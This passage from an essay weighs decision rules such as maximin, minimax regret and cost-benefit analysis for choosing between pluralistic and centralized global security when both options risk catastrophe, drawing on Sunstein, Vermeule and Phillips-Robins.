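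The security choice arguably meets every condition except the one about gains. Pluralistic security scores 40 points more than centralized security if defense dominates, and most people would care about a difference that large. The minimum isn't really guaranteed either, since centralized security's 45 is an average that includes permanent tyranny. The condition that threats be realistic also depends on probabilities because, as Sunstein notes, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic requires judging how likely it is.

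Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but finds it attractive in four situations: when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, when they are improbable but so bad that they still dominate the expected value, when very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Only the last situation fits a chooser who knows nothing about the probabilities, and even there Sunstein sees difficulties if avoiding the danger means giving up very large gains.

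In his 2024 article, Sunstein defends maximin against the common objection that it assumes infinite risk aversion. He replies that this objection presupposes that people have probabilities to work with. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't require giving up too much. In the security table, the gains aren't similar. Whether one worst case is much worse depends on how people compare extinction with permanent tyranny.

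Precaution can support more than one decision rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hansson identifies it with maximin, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. As the payoff table showed, the two rules can select different arrangements.

### Catastrophe on both sides

If pluralistic security could end in extinction, centralized security could end in permanent tyranny, and the intermediate arrangement carries some risk of each, then a principle that rejects every option that could lead to irreversible catastrophe rejects all three. A Cato Institute article makes this complaint about the precautionary principle in general, saying that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

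Defenders reply that most versions of the principle cover only severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply works in cases like asbestos, where restricting the material did little harm compared with the lung disease that asbestos caused. The reply doesn't help when both dangers are about as severe as any can be.

Maximin can break the deadlock by ranking the catastrophes, but its choice then depends on the ranking. If extinction scores −100 and permanent tyranny −99, maximin selects centralized security, even if tyranny is nearly certain under it and extinction is a one-in-a-million risk under pluralism. Reversing the scores makes it select pluralistic security, even if extinction is nearly certain. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the two options tie. They also tie if the authority might fail to prevent extinction, since every arrangement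 could then end in extinction, unless tyranny is worse. Phillips-Robins finds the same problem in ordinary pandemic policy, where no measure rules out the worst case.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* that when a government agency has good reason to decide but no reason to prefer either option, even flipping a coin may be rational, and courts should accept the result. That is reasonable for a regulator who can revise the decision later, but a coin toss would be much harder to justify to people who had to live permanently under a world government as a result.

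Alternatively, precaution may be more about how people proceed than what they choose. *There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that no single decision rule captures precaution, and looks instead to a range of practices used in navigation. For security, this might mean taking small steps and preserving the ability to turn back. This approach would favor arrangements that people could still leave, but it would give no guidance if every available step were irreversible.

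### How agencies could handle extreme risks

Government agencies already have to decide what to do about uncertain catastrophes, and Phillips-Robins finds that US agencies often ignore them. Some models used for the government's estimate of the cost of carbon emissions leave out extreme warming, and the Supreme Court has let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances.

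He rejects the precautionary principle as a remedy. If a new heart drug would probably save thousands of lives but had a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden defect, maximin would keep it off the market. He recommends that agencies start with a numerical comparison of costs and benefits, then make the case in words, because the numbers can be misleading.

Extreme outcomes may be much more common than a bell curve would suggest. By one estimate, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has about a 5% chance of causing more than five degrees of warming. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about six degrees, but if they have a "fat tail", the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. Nobody knows which is correct, and the expected damage depends heavily on the answer.

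A tiny probability of an enormous loss can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and if extinction is bad enough, even that chance could justify a ban. Phillips-Robins answers that the more extravagant the estimate, the more weight people should give to their general experience of similar claims. In some Bayesian models, the expected value of a policy even falls as its claimed benefit rises.

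In the earlier calculation, extinction scored −1,000,000 and a 1-in-25,000 chance of offense dominance was enough to justify centralizing. He would probably take such a result as a reason to check the estimates and look for a convincing argument in words before anyone used it to justify a world government.

Phillips-Robins also proposes that agencies report every year on the extreme risks in their field, giving expert estimates of each risk's likelihood and severity and stating how uncertain those estimates are. Advocates of a world authority or of independent powers could meet the same standard by stating the range of probabilities they consider reasonable for offense dominance and for capture, and identifying where in that range their recommendation would change.
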